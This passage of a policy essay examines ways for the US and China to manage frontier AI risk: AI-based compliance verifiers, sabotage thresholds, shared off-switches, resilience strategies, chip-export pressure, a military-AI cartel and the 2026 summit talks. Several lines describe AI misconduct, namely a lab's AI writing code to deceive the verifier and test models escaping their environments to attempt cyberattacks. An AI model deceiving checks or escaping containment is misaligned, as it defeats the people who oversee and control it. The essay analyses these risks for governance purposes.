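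Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid that problem by using an AI system as the inspector. It would read the code and commands on the premises and report only whether the laboratory was complying. The owner could erase the AI's memory after each visit, so it wouldn't remember a clever method as a human inspector would.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. With *n* answers, a rival can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions could pick out one design from about a million. The two states would have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often anyone could ask them.

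From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar device to check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing how the warheads were designed. The detector sat behind an "information barrier" and showed only a green or red light to indicate, for example, whether a container held at least an agreed amount of plutonium. The owner had to be sure that the device didn't record secrets, and the inspectors that the owner hadn't rigged it to show green. Engineers built prototypes, but the two countries never used them to verify a treaty.

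An AI verifier would be harder to trust than a plutonium detector. The best one would probably run on an American model, which a Chinese laboratory would suspect of spying. The laboratory's own AI might also write code that deceived the verifier. Each government could supply its own verifier, and a laboratory would pass only if both approved. But a dishonest government could then program its verifier to fail every rival.

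Hendrycks and colleagues called such verifiers "speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025. The same paper lists preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame" problem, one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. It lists watching rival projects and adapting verification as "wicked" problems, which have neither. If they are right, governments will be able to sabotage a project well before they can reliably check whether sabotage is justified.

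Even a perfect verifier would need a test to apply, so the rivals would still have to agree on what makes a project destabilizing. They could at least argue about it before accusing anyone.

### A switch that several states control

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches only in passing, as the multilateral counterpart of sabotage, and don't describe how one would work. The most important choice would be how many states had to agree before a project stopped. Suppose five states hold keys, and each would vote to stop 90 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are:

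| Votes needed | Dangerous projects stopped | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | More than 99.9% | 41% |
| Three | 99% | 0.9% |
| Five | 59% | 0.001% |

A majority rule does well on both counts, but only if the five states have separate evidence. It would be impossible if only the United States and China held keys. Either one key would be enough for a shutdown, and the more nervous state could stop any project, or both would be needed, and each state could veto the shutdown of its own. A workable switch would therefore need other countries to hold keys, and both superpowers would have to accept being outvoted.

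States would also have to decide which projects the switch stopped. If it stopped every keyholder's frontier research at once, nobody could use it simply to get ahead. In the earlier example, a government with little to fear from retaliation would sabotage any project with more than an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. If stopping the rival also set back that government's own progress by 15 units, its threshold would rise to (3 + 15 + 3) / 53, or 40 percent, and it would no longer stop the project with a 32 percent chance of being dangerous. A state with a weaker AI industry would lose less from a general halt, and might call for one so that it had time to catch up.

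One clear advantage of a shutdown over sabotage is that the owner can turn the computers back on. A company shut down by mistake might lose a few weeks instead of a data center. But anyone who hacked the shutdown switch could shut down a rival's AI industry at will, perhaps at the start of a war, so both militaries would have good reason to oppose installing it. A state could also cheat by keeping some chips disconnected from the switch.

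### Mazarr's alternative to preventive threats

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers who criticized MAIM in 2025, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks MAIM's supporters are wrong to prepare for one state's sudden leap to overwhelming power, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, in some fields long before others, and many discoveries to take years to become useful products or weapons. If he is right, there will be no single moment when a state's rivals must attack it or submit.

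The speed of the change also matters in Fearon's theory of war. In the earlier example, the trailing state gained by fighting because its chance of winning was about to fall by 30 percentage points, which was more than the two sides' combined losses from war, equal to 20 points. The relevant fall is the one that happens before the two states can bargain again. If the chance instead falls by 5 points a year for six years and the states can bargain every year, the trailing state does better to accept a slightly worse settlement each year than to fight.

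Mazarr calls the strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** Each country formally promises not to attack the other's AI development, and the United States shows that it won't use new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence.** American agencies track AI programs in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse or loss of control, and learn to identify who is behind an attack.
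- **Investment.** The United States spends enough on AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It disperses, conceals and defends its AI facilities, and strengthens its infrastructure and cybersecurity more broadly. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The other parts would make the promise not to sabotage easier to keep, because a government gives up little by making it if it can see what its rival is doing, isn't far behind and could recover from an attack. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which relied on retaliation rather than a standing threat to strike first.

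Chinese officials would find the strategy hard to interpret, though. The United States would promise restraint while spying more closely, spending more on AI and hiding its data centers, which a state preparing to dominate China would also do. The strategy also lets the race continue. Mazarr includes work on AI alignment and control, but a careless laboratory could keep running a dangerous experiment while everyone else improved their defenses.

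Whether Mazarr's approach would work depends largely on how gradual the change is. So far, Chinese developers have stayed months behind American ones, and no company has suddenly gained a lead its rivals couldn't close. But the British hacking tests showed that an important capability can appear suddenly. Mazarr concedes that leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the facts, and that a single obvious threshold could make leaders fear strategic defeat. He thinks neither government currently sees the race that way.

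### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, aims to help the United States survive a rival's breakthrough instead of preventing one, and it doesn't depend on a promise from China. The name recalls nuclear planning, in which a country rides out an attack if it can absorb it and still respond. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles on submarines that the other side couldn't reliably find, neither had to launch at the first warning of an attack. Their leaders could wait to see whether the warning was true.

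Frelinger and Mueller want something similar for AI. They want the United States to protect its AI industry, develop ways to counter any AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. A government that expected to survive a rival's success would have less need to judge early, on poor evidence, whether the rival's project was dangerous.

In the threshold formula, resilience reduces H, the harm that sabotage would avert. Suppose better defenses lower H from 100 to 30. With K and F still at 3, and an even chance that sabotage works, the low-cost government's threshold rises from 11 percent to 6 / (15 + 3), or 33 percent. It would then not sabotage the project with a 32 percent chance of being dangerous. It could reach that decision without inspectors, a treaty, or any concern for the people it might harm.

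The strategy assumes that the first state to get AGI won't have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller say the opposite expectation is driving the race. If the first mover could disarm its rivals within weeks, no rival could withstand its success. If disarming them took years, a rival a few months behind might get its own AGI first, unless the first mover stopped it from catching up.

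Frelinger and Mueller's assumption has some historical support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from consolidating its control over eastern Europe or building its own bomb. But the American arsenal was small for most of that time, and an AI system, unlike a bomb, might help build its successor.

Resilience also protects the people who pay for it. Many countries that an uncontrolled AI system might harm can't afford the spare data centers and new defenses that the United States can.

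### Trading pressure for a slowdown

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose using economic pressure to get both superpowers to slow down. They wrote soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development. Unreleased models at American companies had escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Mazarr expected separate, accumulating dangers of this kind.

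Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to win a deal that binds both countries. Limiting AI chip sales is the most obvious way to do this, since Washington already controls those exports.

Suppose China is seven months behind and expects to catch up within two years. A deal that froze the gap at seven months would be worse for China than no deal. But if China expected new chip limits to widen the gap to 12 months, the same deal would be better than none.

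The threat works only if China believes that Washington will hold back, or lift its limits, in return for an agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips on November 16. Existing restrictions can help win a deal only if American negotiators are free to trade them away. China can also apply pressure, because American companies depend on its rare earths, metals used in many electronic products.

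Threatening chip limits has some advantages over threatening sabotage. The limits are public and reversible, and a government can impose them without deciding which Chinese laboratory is dangerous. But they burden many harmless companies, and Beijing already calls them coercion. Each side would still need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

Some people doubt that a slowdown would make sabotage less likely. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, a slowdown without inspections would give governments more time to misjudge one another. But her solution requires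 openness, and companies and states in a fast race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

### An AI cartel

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control won't work for AI. Nuclear weapons programs need unusual facilities that outsiders can recognize, whereas military and civilian AI often use the same models and chips. To verify a limit on AI, an inspector would therefore have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

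One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognize instead of limiting AI as a whole. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards for military systems, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products and help with compliance costs, while companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets.

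Rivals have formed such a group before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. They cooperated despite the Cold War because none of them wanted more countries to get the bomb. The countries that had to buy from them had no part in writing the rules.

An AI cartel would have the same legitimacy problem, and companies could use its standards to keep out competitors. It would also ease some fears more than others. If China could see that an American data center wasn't running military systems, it would have less reason to fear an attack from there. But an intelligence recursion might happen in an entirely civilian laboratory. The owner could mark every system correctly and still lose control of one, or gain a lead that it later used militarily.

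### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the September summit, the two countries created a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due no later than November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

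The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms the dialogue and the channel but calls the subject "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless so far, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement that limited one or the other.

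Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific, requiring each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons.

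On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to the same article, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

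Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". But he added that "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention guardrails. Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

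These talks didn't produce limits, inspections or an agreed way to judge a project. The channel could still prevent a serious mistake, because a government with an alarming intelligence report could ask the other about it before acting. Shared testing methods would also help if both governments accepted the results, since they could then argue about what a model's score meant without also arguing about how to measure it.

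A government that used the incident channel to report an escaped AI system would be giving its rival evidence that the project was dangerous, and perhaps a reason to sabotage it. American aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots who hid their mistakes. Since the 1970s, they have generally waived penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly to a confidential program run by NASA. The United States and China could likewise promise not to use a reported incident as grounds for sabotage, provided the reporting government had stopped the system and was cooperating. An exception for the worst incidents would be hard to avoid, and each government would want to decide for itself which incidents qualified.

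### When one side alleges a violation

Defenders of deterrence think an agreement without a threat behind it would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues argue this about a voluntary moratorium, under which developers would stop once their systems reached dangerous capabilities. They point out that militaries want those capabilities and that each side would fear the other's secret work. They conclude that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

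The history of arms control only partly supports them. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The main penalty for cheating was that the other side could leave the treaty and build missiles again, and neither side threatened to bomb the other's factories.

That penalty takes years to work, which was tolerable because a few hundred extra missiles wouldn't have let either side disarm the other. Resuming one's own AI research would be a poor answer to a rival that had secretly started a recursion and might finish it within weeks. In that case, Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that only a faster, more forceful threat would deter cheating. If a recursion took a year or more, other states could first cut off chips and trade or end their own restraint. Mazarr's promise not to attack would also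 last longer in a slow crisis.

The 1987 treaty also shows how the problem of judgement can return after inspections end, as they did in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, and Russia denied it. America's NATO allies eventually backed the accusation, but no institution had the authority over both countries to settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

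The two governments were at least arguing about a narrow question, whether a particular missile could fly farther than 500 kilometers. An AI agreement with precise limits would narrow the question in the same way. It could also make refusing an inspection a violation, so nobody would have to guess why the owner refused. But a government that established a violation would still have to decide what response the violation justified. MIRI's draft agreement leaves the first judgement of the evidence to the member that wants to act.
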